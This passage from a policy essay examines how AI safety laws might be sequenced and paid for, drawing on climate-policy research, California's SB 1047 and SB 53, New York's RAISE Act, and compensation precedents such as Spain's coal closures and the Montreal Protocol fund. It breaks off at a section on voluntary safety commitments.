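Researchers have studied sequencing most closely in climate policy. Many economists regard a carbon price, meaning a tax on emissions or a market in emission permits, as the most efficient way to cut emissions, but it imposes visible costs on polluters and consumers. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), by Jonas Meckling and three colleagues, argues that governments should first build up industries that would gain from such a price. Its main finding, as reported by E&E News, is that about two-thirds of the 54 national and subnational jurisdictions that had introduced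 carbon pricing by 2013 had already adopted a feed-in tariff or a renewable portfolio standard. A feed-in tariff guarantees renewable producers a price for their power, and a renewable portfolio standard makes utilities buy a share of their power from renewable sources.

These policies give concentrated benefits to a small group, the reverse of the pattern that makes safety laws hard to pass. The companies that receive them have the money and the motive to lobby for more climate policy. In Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, Eric Biber calls the result a "green spiral", in which clean-energy firms win stronger policies that help them grow further. He recommends concentrating subsidies on a few sectors, because money spread thinly would not lead anyone to make an investment worth defending. Nina Kelsey, who coined the term "green spiral", told E&E News that plans for emissions markets failed in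 Australia and in the US Congress, where strong renewable-energy policies were not already in place.

*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found the same order consistently among the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. It also noted that there had been little evidence beyond selected policies, sectors and single-country studies.

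None of this shows that the early policies caused the later ones. All 54 jurisdictions had carbon pricing, and a fair test would also include places that supported renewables but never adopted it. Trachtman (2019), in *Building Climate Policy in the States*, counts 28 American states that had adopted renewable portfolio standards since 1990. Only about ten states had a carbon price by 2019. Governments may also pass the easier policy first just because it is easier, and voters who care about the climate may demand both. Meckling and Trachtman (2024), in *The home state effect*, argue that state policies can change what firms want from national policy. But they found that politics explained one apparent link between earlier state laws and utilities' positions better than the costs the utilities had already absorbed did.

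For *Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, Trachtman, Inal and Meckling (2025) interviewed 32 people involved in four climate bills that passed in Colorado, Illinois and New York after Democrats won full control of those states in 2018. They found that the clean-energy industry mattered less than the carrots-first theory suggests. It worked mainly on provisions that affected its own business, while environmental groups and unions did more to get the bills passed.

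In Illinois, an earlier law did help a later one pass, because groups had organised around the first. The Future Energy Jobs Act of 2016 subsidised two struggling nuclear plants and strengthened the state's renewable standard. Environmental groups that had come together over that law kept their coalition going. Unions and environmental justice groups, which represent communities exposed to pollution, felt that they had been too passive in 2016 and came back with more demands. One advocate recalled that their side had about 15 lobbyists the second time, whereas in the past it might have had three against 50 opponents. In 2021 the coalition won the much broader Climate and Equitable Jobs Act.

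Other conditions were unusually favourable. A bribery scandal had weakened the state's largest utility, and the unions needed a new law because a major nuclear plant was days from closing. Trachtman and colleagues also studied only bills that passed in Democratic-controlled states, so their interviews cannot show how often a partial law leads to a stronger one.

In Colorado, advocates got a climate law passed partly by leaving it vague. One interviewee described it as a "blank directive" to regulators, which gave opponents little to attack. The governor's office had removed the deadlines for writing the rules, and legislators later had to pass another bill to set one. The first law gave environmental groups something to enforce, but they eventually had to sue the state for failing to act.

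Governments can also wait too long before moving to the harder policy. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, by Luo, Peng and colleagues, simulated the US energy system with subsidies followed by a carbon price. Peng reports in *What About Emissions?* that relying on subsidies for up to ten years raised the carbon price needed in 2050 by 11 per cent, compared with pricing carbon from the start. Waiting twenty years raised it by as much as 40 per cent, and by 67 per cent if the subsidies were also intermittent. Subsidies helped clean industries grow but did not substantially weaken fossil-fuel companies. The model estimates emissions and costs but cannot predict whether legislators would ever adopt the carbon price.

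The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 provided large clean-energy subsidies. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, thinks they could have prepared the United States for a carbon price. Congress cut back many of the subsidies in 2025, in the same budget bill from which senators had removed the AI moratorium.

AI safety has no close equivalent of the wind and solar industries. Subsidising AI developers would enrich the companies being regulated, and the likely counterparts of clean-energy firms (auditors, model testers and security companies) are still small. Evidence from Illinois suggests that the more valuable result of an early AI law may be a group of organisations that have learned to work together.

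### When a small step reduces support

A small step can also weaken support for a larger one. Seth Werfel tested this in Japan, where the government had been urging people to save electricity since the Fukushima nuclear accident. Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) describes his survey of about 12,000 people. Everyone answered a question about raising a tax on carbon emissions, but half also received a checklist for marking the ways they saved energy. Those who received the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support the tax.

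Werfel later gave the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it before. Opposition to government action rose most among those who ticked the most boxes. A checklist with only one very easy action had no effect. He thinks people who felt they had done enough saw less need for the government to make them do more. He also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself reduced support for government action, but the results were inconclusive.

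Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities found a similar effect when the small step was a public policy. They asked people about a carbon tax and a "nudge", a rule that enrols households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opt out. They varied either whether participants could choose the nudge as well as the tax or which policy participants considered first.

| Participants and nudge | Support for tax when offered alone or first | Support for tax when nudge offered with it or first |
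| --- | --- | --- |
| 201 people, green-energy nudge | 70 per cent | 55 per cent |
| People told to expect a costlier tax, green-energy nudge | 45 per cent | 26 per cent |
| People told to expect a costlier tax, pension-savings nudge | 44 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Larger general sample, green-energy nudge | 61 per cent | 43 per cent |
| Alumni of a public policy school, green-energy nudge | 76 per cent | 59 per cent |

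The pension nudge made no difference, so the effect was not due to reluctance to adopt two policies at once. Participants seem to have overestimated what the green nudge could do. In the first experiment they rated it about as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions much more. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70 per cent when the tax came first and 60 per cent when the nudge came first. When the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect, support for the tax rose to 72 per cent, and support for the nudge did not fall significantly.

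Gao (2019), by contrast, found that adopting low-carbon technology improved people's attitudes towards action on climate change. The effect may depend on whether people see what they have done as a start or as enough. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal.

These experiments measured opinions about hypothetical policies within a single survey. A real law also creates organisations and reveals its costs, and a questionnaire can't reproduce those effects. The results for the policy alumni are harder to dismiss, because 54 per cent of them said they had held a job in which they influenced policy. A legislator who has just voted for an AI transparency law might well overestimate its effect and feel less need for audits.

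A simple remedy is for advocates to say plainly how much a first law leaves undone. But they also want to thank its sponsors and impress their donors, and calling the law historic makes both easier.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire auditors every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many venture investors opposed it. In August legislators dropped the proposed agency and limited when the state could sue before harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes of this kind, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill.

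Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public a "false sense of security". His worry resembles the effect in the carbon-tax experiments, although he raised it against a fairly strong law. He also asked a group of experts to advise the state. One of them was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill.

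Two months after the veto, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the campaign for SB 1047 had probably made the next law harder to pass. It had galvanised opponents, who now knew one another and had tested their arguments. Many had remained strongly opposed even after substantial concessions. Leicht thought safety groups should have used those years to build institutions such as the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models and gather expertise. These institutes had met much less resistance.

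SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto. In June 2025 the governor's experts had recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener added provisions along those lines to a bill he had already introduced. SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's duty to take reasonable care and its shutdown requirement. A draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. They also limited the heaviest duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most start-ups had little to fear from the bill.

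Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Several technology trade associations opposed the bill, though the campaign against it was milder than the one in 2024.

SB 53 passed despite Leicht's fear that the failure of SB 1047 might block another bill. The failure gave Wiener a detailed list of objections and led the governor to commission advice that he could hardly ignore. But the opposition affected the new law, which leaves out most of what made SB 1047 controversial. The industry network Leading the Future launched a month before SB 53 became law. The vetoed bill probably helped get companies to disclose their plans, but it is hard to find much progress toward making them legally responsible for preventing a catastrophe.

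### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes had written a stronger bill, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Venture investors and technology trade groups lobbied against it. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes with the sponsors, bringing the text much closer to California's new law.

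The final version dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. It went further than California's law in some ways, requiring incidents to be reported within 72 hours instead of 15 days and creating an office in New York's financial regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law when Hochul signed it in December, and called for federal legislation.

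California's SB 53 seems to have made it easier for Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, because she could tell companies that she was extending a standard they already had to meet. But it also seems to have given opponents of the original bill a weaker model to point to. If California had not acted, Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act, or she might have signed something stronger. *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) warns that a politically successful first step in climate policy can lock in choices that are hard to improve. SB 53 may have had this effect in New York within three months.

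Illinois provides better evidence that states can build on one another's laws. SB 315, which its legislature passed in 2026, requires outside audits, which neither the California nor the New York law does. Published safety plans give auditors something to check developers against. Because developers had already written those plans, they had less reason to claim that the basic duties were unworkable. Bullock's complaints that developers pay the auditors and that the standards are vague suggest that legislators revived SB 1047's audits in a weaker form.

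The same people and organisations worked on several of these four bills, but that does not show that they planned the sequence of a failed bill, a modest law, a copy and an addition, or that each step led to the next. The states' politics differ, and AI advanced quickly between the bills. By 2026 the models were more capable and the public was more worried, which could have led Illinois to pass an audit law even if California had done nothing. The legislators acted before the Hugging Face attack, so the later intrusions cannot explain the Illinois law.

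A better test would compare the votes of the same legislators, or the positions of the same companies, before and after an AI law took effect. OpenAI's record fits the home state effect. It opposed SB 1047, sought to soften SB 53, and in 2026 called for federal rules. A company that already complies with California's law would spend less to comply with a similar federal one. But it might also want a federal law to escape stricter state laws, and by the autumn OpenAI had its own intrusions to answer for.

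State laws may therefore make a federal law more likely while encouraging companies to demand broad preemption in return. For later laws to be stronger, advocates need each new bill to preserve the states' power to add duties. Hochul's changes show that even a state with this power may choose to match another state's law instead of going further.

### Making prevention visible

A successful AI safety law may have no visible results, because nobody sees the attack that an audit prevented. Leicht points out that such laws impose burdens before they bring benefits, since the paperwork starts at once but the danger may be years away. Fernandez and Rodrik's hopeful cases do not have this problem, because an exporter who gains from trade reform can see the gain in her accounts.

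Even ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence that a law works. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 2 per cent a year without the law and 1 per cent with it. The chance of getting through ten years safely is then 82 per cent without the law and 90 per cent with it. Someone who initially thought the law was equally likely to have this effect or none should be only about 53 per cent confident that it works after ten safe years. The car safety law of 1966 was easier to judge, because researchers could count road deaths every year.

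Years without a disaster may even discredit the people who warned of one. Governments and companies spent huge sums repairing software before 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that programmers had exaggerated the danger. Leicht describes a similar reaction to warnings about AI and biological weapons. Advocates usually hedged these warnings, but some policymakers came away thinking the risk was more urgent than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the current risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility.

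Advocates can avoid some of this by choosing successes that people can observe, and the earliest one available concerns costs. California's frontier developers have continued to release new models since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, although opponents of SB 1047 had predicted that regulation would drive AI development out of the state. This doesn't prove that SB 53 has made anyone safer, and SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. But in less than a year, it has helped settle the uncertainty that Fernandez and Rodrik thought kept useful reforms from passing.

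Evidence of safety has to come from events that happen more often than disasters. Aviation regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and an AI regulator could do the same with incident reports. Specific cases would be the most persuasive. For example, a developer might report that a model got round a safeguard, and the regulator might warn other companies, one of which finds and fixes the same fault. Or an auditor might catch a company breaking its own safety plan. In either case, a legislator could tell voters about something the law had done.

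Counts of incident reports or safety plans are risky evidence of a law's early success. Reports could rise because systems are becoming more dangerous or because companies are becoming more honest, and a developer can publish a long safety plan without changing its practices. Supporters should say in advance what they expect, for example that reports will rise for two years as companies learn to file them. Otherwise, opponents can cite a rise as evidence that the law has failed, or a fall as proof that it is unnecessary.

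A government body that can examine models also produces visible results before any disaster. Leicht supports the safety institutes partly because a body that has given good advice for several years will have more influence when the next policy window opens. He wrote that the American institute was vulnerable because the Biden administration had created it alongside more contested policies. In 2025 the Trump administration kept the institute but changed its mission and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under the June 2026 federal draft, the center would have run the draft's new system.

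SB 53 requires California to publish an anonymised summary of incident reports every year from 2027. Readers will need enough detail to tell a serious fault from a trivial one, but companies will want the state to reveal as little as possible. If the summaries contain only totals, they will do little to persuade a sceptical legislator that the next law is worth passing.

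## Paying for losses with compensation and outside money

Opponents who are not persuaded by experience may still accept a reform if somebody compensates them. A side payment is money or another concession that an actor receives in return for accepting a policy. Governments have offered side payments to coal miners, factory workers and whole countries, and the results have depended heavily on whether the recipients believed the money would arrive. No legislature seems to have offered AI developers cash for accepting a safety law, but several laws and bills contain concessions that are worth money.

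### When winners could pay losers

In the earlier example, a safety rule was worth $200 million to the public and cost five firms $100 million in total. A government could tax each of the 100 million beneficiaries $1 and give each firm $20 million. Each beneficiary would still gain $1, and the firms would lose nothing. Because the tax is compulsory, no beneficiary could leave others to pay.

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed a test that a reform passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. The test may be enough for an economist who is ranking policies, but a firm with a $20 million bill won't stop lobbying just because the winners could have paid it.

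To actually compensate the losers, officials have to find out who lost and how much, and firms know their own costs much better than officials do. If each of the five firms claims $35 million, the government pays out $175 million and the public keeps only $25 million of its gain. If each claims $45 million, the claims total $225 million, more than the rule's $200 million benefit, and a government that believes them will drop a worthwhile rule.

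Generous payments can also encourage people to create the harm they are paid to stop. Some factories in China, India and elsewhere released HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, when they made a common refrigerant. Under a UN scheme, they could earn credits for destroying the gas and sell them to companies in rich countries. The lawyer Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million, while the credits would bring in about €4.7 billion. Some plants had a reason to keep making the refrigerant because they stood to earn more from the credits than from selling it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

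Even an honest and accurate promise can fail, because the government needs the losers' consent only before the vote. Suppose a miner will receive $20,000 a year for ten years if a pit closes. She expects the first payment, but thinks that in each later year there is a one-in-five chance that politicians will cancel the scheme for good. The promise is then worth about $89,000 to her, less than half its $200,000 face value. She may reasonably vote against a deal that would compensate her in full if everyone kept to it.

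### Why people doubt the promises

Gazmararian and Tingley argue in *Uncertain Futures* (2023) that most resistance to climate policy in American coal, oil and gas communities comes from doubt about whether promised help will arrive and last. Using surveys, interviews and case studies, they found that people there often had practical objections to the energy transition, and that many didn't believe they would get lasting compensation, investment or retraining. Marsh, reporting on a talk the two gave at Harvard, writes that Gazmararian asked visitors at county fairs about a federal promise to invest in their community for ten years. More than 70 per cent did not believe the government would keep it. Fair visitors are not a random sample, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a high figure.

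Their doubts have some basis in history. The eastern coalfields that had gained from the scrubber rule of 1977 stood to lose from the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which reduced demand for high-sulphur coal. Senator Robert Byrd proposed an amendment to compensate people who lost their jobs, and the Senate rejected it by one vote. Tingley explains to Wallace in *What the clean energy boom means for fossil fuel communities* that opponents worried about the precedent, since anyone who lost from a later federal policy could ask for the same. The final law included a smaller scheme, which legislators later cut back and did not renew.

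A single immediate payment avoids the risk of cancellation, but Gazmararian and Tingley think it is too little help for a transition that will take decades. It also goes to individuals, although a mine closure takes away the taxes that fund local schools and other services. Gazmararian asked people how many of the ten friends and relatives they knew best worked in coal, and the most common answer was nine or ten. That can't be accurate in most places, but it suggests that residents see losing the mine as a loss for the whole community. In earlier survey work by Tingley and two colleagues, people in fossil fuel communities were more likely than the general public to want compensation spread across the community.

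Gazmararian and Tingley recommend making broken promises easier to detect. In Minnesota, unions suspected that clean-energy companies were bringing in workers from other states, so they photographed employee car parks and counted the out-of-state licence plates. They took the results to the state's utility regulator and lobbied for a rule requiring companies to disclose how many out-of-state workers they hire. Disclosure gives residents grounds to complain, but it doesn't stop a new government from cancelling a scheme openly. In *Can Credibility Overcome Elite Polarization?*, Hopkins and Sigler (2024) consider whether credible promises would be enough while political leaders remain so divided.

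### What compensation does to votes

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US compensation scheme that President Kennedy proposed in 1962, offered retraining and other help to workers who lost their jobs because of trade. Ronald Reagan cut it in the 1980s, and it closed to new applicants in July 2022.

In *Costly Jobs*, Margalit (2011) used applications to the scheme to measure where trade had eliminated jobs, then compared them with presidential votes in 3,111 counties. Voters punished the president more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. According to *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a Cambridge University Press release on the article, George W. Bush lost about 180,000 votes in 2004 as a result, or one for every 7.1 jobs. The penalty was smaller where workers had won their claims.

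That last result is encouraging, but officials did not approve applications at random. Between late 2000 and late 2004, they approved 90 per cent of applications from makers of men's clothing but only 57 per cent of those from the motor industry. Clothing towns may have voted differently from car towns for reasons unrelated to the approvals. Party politics may also have affected approvals. In data from 1980 to 2005, the chance of approval in a Democratic-voting state fell by about 10 per cent when a Republican president replaced a Democrat.

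Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, use a better design to study a narrower question, whether delays in compensation affect votes. Decisions were often late. In 2009 they took 153 days on average, although the law allowed 40. The Labor Department assigned each application to one of 20 to 30 investigators, largely by workload. Some investigators were habitually slower than others, so the share of a county's applications that went to slow ones was close to random. Counties where that share was higher gave Donald Trump, who campaigned against trade agreements, more of their vote in 2016. This suggests that a government can lose support by paying late, even if it pays what it promised.

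The clearest success comes from Spain. In October 2018 its Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019, which meant 1,677 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. The others would get €10,000, retraining, and 35 days' pay for each year they had worked. The agreement also provided €250 million between 2019 and 2027 to support and invest in the affected municipalities.

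*How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (Bolet, Green and González-Eguino, 2023) tested what this did to the Socialist vote in the April 2019 general election. It used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in the party's vote share in 108 mining municipalities with the change in 416 similar municipalities in the same three provinces that the policy did not affect. The two groups' Socialist vote shares had moved in parallel since 2008, but in 2019 the party's share rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities. Another study of Spain, which the paper cites, found that the governing party's share fell by 1.6 points in places where a company moved jobs abroad.

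The election came eight months before the deadline for closing the mines and before most of the money could have arrived. Voters were responding to a promise, so the distrust that Gazmararian and Tingley found is not universal. Voters may have believed the promise partly because unions the miners trusted had negotiated the deal, explained it at local assemblies and publicly endorsed the Socialists before the vote. The Socialists' gain was no larger in municipalities with more miners, which suggests that individual payments were not the main cause. It was larger in Asturias, where 31 per cent of mining workers belonged to a union, than in the other two provinces, where about 20 per cent did. That evidence is weaker than the main result because it compares one province with only two others, and Asturias may differ from them in other ways.

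In the United States, Balcazar and Lee found that delays had the largest effect in counties with more union bargaining, where workers were more likely to hear about them. Unions seem to spread news of a government's conduct, whether good or bad.

Spain's case was also easy. The mines depended on subsidies that the EU was forcing the government to end, so unions and companies had little to gain by holding out. The industry was also small enough for the government to afford the compensation. Frontier AI developers are growing quickly and have no reason to think their business is ending, so they could demand far more.

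### Paying countries to join a treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, but China and India could have undone the agreement by using the same chemicals in millions of new refrigerators. Neither would join without receiving money and technology. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, and both countries then joined.

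Under Article 10, in the text published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), the mechanism "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries that comply. An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying, beyond what a factory would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator maker needs a $1 million production line that doesn't use the banned chemical. It would soon have spent $300,000 on replacing its old line, and the new one will save it $100,000 in materials, so the incremental cost is $600,000. The word "agreed" also limits exaggerated claims, because parties drew up a list of the kinds of cost that count, and the fund's committee approves each project. The HFC-23 credits had no such check, and their price depended on the carbon market.

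Two other features made the promise easier to believe. Developing countries have the same voting power in the fund as rich ones. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a case study of the fund's development, calls this "an almost revolutionary precedent". The Protocol also recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the money and technology they receive. If rich countries stop paying, a developing country can notify the other parties that it is unable to comply, and they must meet to decide what to do before taking any action against it.

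The Multilateral Fund has lasted more than thirty years. Its budget is renewed every three years, according to its website, so donors have had many chances to stop contributing. The renewal agreed at the parties' 35th meeting was just under $1 billion, the largest until then, according to the research institute IISD. In July 2026 the fund's committee approved $111 million for projects in 93 countries, according to the fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). Talks on the next budget were expected in November, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Documents from UNEP estimate that the fund will need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029.

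Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the talks over the fund and technology transfer with much of the Protocol's success, but warns against copying it elsewhere. It also helped that relatively few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and the Protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join therefore lost both money and access to a market. Nobody can say how many countries the payments would have won over without the trade restrictions.

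The Just Energy Transition Partnerships were a looser arrangement, in which groups of rich countries promised to help coal-dependent countries move to cleaner power. France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU offered South Africa $8.5 billion in 2021, and Indonesia, Vietnam and Senegal later got similar offers. South Africa estimated that it needed $98 billion over five years. Only about 4 per cent of the original offer was in grants. Most of the rest was loans, which compensate a country only by the amount they save it compared with its other borrowing. For example, a $100 million loan at two percentage points below the market rate saves $2 million in interest in the first year.

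South Africa has since postponed the closure of three old coal stations, after years of power cuts. In March 2025, two months after a change of president, the United States left the partnerships with South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam. No treaty obliged it to stay, and the partnerships had no equivalent of the Montreal clause that ties recipients' duties to the money they receive.

### When outside money causes delay

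The timing of outside money also matters. *Can Foreign Aid Accelerate Stabilisation?* (Casella and Eichengreen, 1996) models a country that needs to stabilise its economy but whose factions disagree about who should bear the cost. Each faction shows its strength by holding out, hoping the other will give in first. In the model, foreign aid brings stabilisation forward if donors decide on it and pay it early enough, but encourages further delay if they decide on it or pay it too late.

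A simpler example gives the intuition. Suppose conceding now would cost a faction 30, and waiting a year would cost it another 10. Without aid, it has some reason to concede now. If donors offer 25 to whoever concedes this year, conceding costs only 5. But if they announce that the 25 will be available next year, conceding now still costs 30, while waiting and then conceding costs 10 plus 30 minus 25, or 15. The faction waits. (The example leaves out what each side learns from watching the other hold out, which matters a great deal in the full model.)

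Legislators who hint at better terms next year therefore give AI companies a reason to reject this year's bill. Putting an expiry date on a concession could counter this, but only if companies believe that legislators won't renew it. AI legislation has not really tested this approach. Industry's terms did get worse between the July and November versions of the FRONTIER Act, but mainly because of an election, and the sponsors had not announced a deadline for accepting the July terms.

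### Who would lose from AI safety rules

Coal policy has obvious losers, with names and addresses. AI safety rules have several groups of possible losers, and they would want different things.

| Possible loser | What it could lose | What it might accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large developers | Staff time, earlier release dates, protection from lawsuits | Preemption, limits on liability |
| Small and open-model developers | Money for fixed costs, freedom to publish models | Exemptions, public computing, help with compliance |
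| US states, under a federal law | Power to write their own rules | Federal grants, or a floor that keeps stricter laws |
| Countries without frontier developers | Early or cheap access to models | Shared computing, models or revenue |

No town depends on releasing untested models the way Spanish mining towns depended on coal. The case for investing in a whole community is therefore much weaker with AI safety regulation, unless a rule slowed the building of data centres that a town had counted on in its budget.

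### Whether large developers should be compensated

Large developers can afford the rules. Even a developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 4 per cent of its revenue on a rule that cost $20 million. The practical reason to compensate them is that they may otherwise spend more than $20 million on blocking a bill.

Compensation can help pass a law without being fair. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The money helped to get the law passed, but hardly anyone would now say the owners deserved it. AI developers have a better claim, since they invested in a lawful business before the rules existed. But safety rules mostly require them to stop putting other people at risk, and a company doesn't usually earn compensation for that.

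Cash compensation would also favor companies that had done less safety work. In the earlier two-firm example, full compensation for compliance would give $10 million to the firm that already did most of what the rule required and $40 million to the one that did not. Any developer that expected such a scheme would have a reason to put off safety work until the government paid for it.

Cash payments to large developers would probably damage the coalition as well, because unions and child-safety groups would struggle to defend a bill that sent public money to OpenAI or Google. Legislators can make cheaper concessions that don't weaken the rules, such as letting a developer file the same incident report with every state.

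### Public computing and help with compliance

Smaller developers and academics have a stronger claim to help because fixed costs are a bigger burden for them. SB 53 creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to the expensive hardware needed for AI research. The consortium's report is due by January 2027, and that part of the law takes effect only once legislators fund it. Researchers and start-ups have been able to support the plan, but it has not yet given them any computing power.

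SB 1047 also contained CalCompute, and many academics and start-ups opposed it anyway. Their opposition is only weak evidence that promising a cluster wins little support, because they also feared the bill's duties. SB 53 exempted most of them, which probably reduced their opposition more than CalCompute did. No survey or comparison of votes seems to have separated the two effects.

Unlike compensation, an exemption costs the Treasury nothing, needs no official to check claims, and doesn't depend on the recipient trusting a future budget. But it leaves out any small developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. Helping small developers comply, instead of exempting them, keeps them covered by the law. A public body could provide a template for a safety plan or test a small company's system for free. The EU AI Act gives small companies free access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can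 develop a system under a regulator's supervision. It is unclear whether any of this has changed how start-ups lobby.

Once running, a computing cluster offered as compensation would create users who want to keep it, and advocates could point to it long before anyone can tell whether the safety rules have prevented a disaster. But those users would be defending CalCompute, and legislators could keep the cluster while repealing the safety duties. A law could tie the two together by giving the cluster a role in safety work, such as running tests for the state.

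### Preemption and liability protection as payment

Preemption is probably the most valuable thing Congress can offer large developers. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year to comply with each of six state laws. A federal law that costs $20 million a year and displaces all six would save it $10 million. If only three states had such laws, the same federal law would cost it $5 million more. Each new state law therefore raises the value of preemption and gives safety advocates more to bargain with in Washington. In practice, the second and third laws cost much less than the first, because California and New York require similar documents.

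The federal government spends nothing on this concession. States give up powers, and residents are worse off if the federal rules protect them less well. The timing also favours developers, which was one of ARI's objections to the FRONTIER Act. The public has to wait for auditors to set up and rely on Congress to fund an agency every year, much like the miner with a ten-year promise. Legislators could delay preemption until the federal system is working, and could also have it end automatically if Congress stopped funding the agency. No federal safety law has passed, so nobody knows whether developers would accept such terms.

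Protection from lawsuits is another non-monetary concession. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would have shielded AI developers from some suits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals made while using their systems. In return, developers would have had to publish technical information about their models. Congress has not passed the bill.

Limiting developers' liability reduces the compensation available to future victims, who have no part in the negotiations, and gives developers less reason to be careful. Vaccine law offers a way to reduce the first problem. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the American market, Congress restricted suits over childhood vaccines and created a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, for people the vaccines injured. A similar fund for AI would be harder to run because officials would struggle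 to trace a harm to one model, and a single catastrophe could empty the fund. If legislators do limit liability, they should probably protect only developers that pass an outside audit, rather than any that publish a plan, since a plan can be cursory.

### Withholding money from states

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order made those states ineligible for the funds from the federal BEAD programme that would remain after states had paid for building networks.

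A threat can look cheaper than a payment because a president can make one without new money from Congress. It also gives states no reason to exaggerate, since they gain nothing by saying that a loss of funds would hurt. But states have to believe a threat for it to work, just as they would a promise, and a threat can turn states that had no strong view into opponents. It could also hurt people waiting for better internet access who had no say in their state's AI law.

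The threat to broadband money did not stop the main frontier laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 the following year. Colorado did replace its broader AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, but the state also faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, so it is hard to tell how much the broadband money mattered. The threat may have had more influence in states that never introduced a bill, but those cases are hard to detect.

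### Sharing AI with other countries

Safety rules could hurt even countries without frontier developers by delaying their access to new models or making it more expensive. Their governments may also suspect that rich countries want to keep the technology for themselves. Some of these countries could weaken an agreement by hosting developers that wanted to escape it.

One precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Proposals for sharing AI's benefits often follow the same pattern, offering computing, access to models or a share of revenue to countries that accept safety rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but the proposal did not require recipients to adopt safety rules. No international agreement has yet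 paid countries to accept such rules.

Chip exports have come closest to serving as compensation for accepting AI safety rules. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have made it easier for some foreign data centres to buy American chips if they met security standards. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. These arrangements suggest that access to chips can persuade governments and companies to make promises about security. They are weaker evidence that it could persuade governments to accept model testing or incident reporting, which would take away more of their independence.

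China and India got good terms in the ozone talks because their refusal to join would have ruined the agreement. By the same logic, an AI fund would pay most to countries with cheap power, large data centres or skilled engineers, and little to the poorest countries, whose refusal would not threaten the agreement. Using benefit-sharing to reduce poverty would need a separate argument and probably a separate budget.

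The form of the benefit also matters. A country that receives a copy of a model can keep it after breaking its side of the bargain. Cloud access is easier to withdraw, which makes it useful for enforcement, but a government may hesitate to make its hospitals or schools depend on a service that the United States can switch off. Voting rights like those in the Multilateral Fund would ease that fear, though the United States might not agree to them.

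Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as an incremental cost. The salaries of a national testing team are easy to count, but the growth a country loses because a model arrives six months late is hard to measure. A fund that tried to cover that lost growth would invite the kind of claims that the ozone negotiators excluded.

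## Why firms make voluntary safety commitments and whether they keep them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a firm to make or keep. Since 2023, leading AI developers have made safety commitments to two American presidents and at an international summit in Seoul, and several have written their own safety policies. Safety advocates need to know how much these promises achieve, partly because legislators may accept a promise in place of a law.

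### Why a company would make a promise

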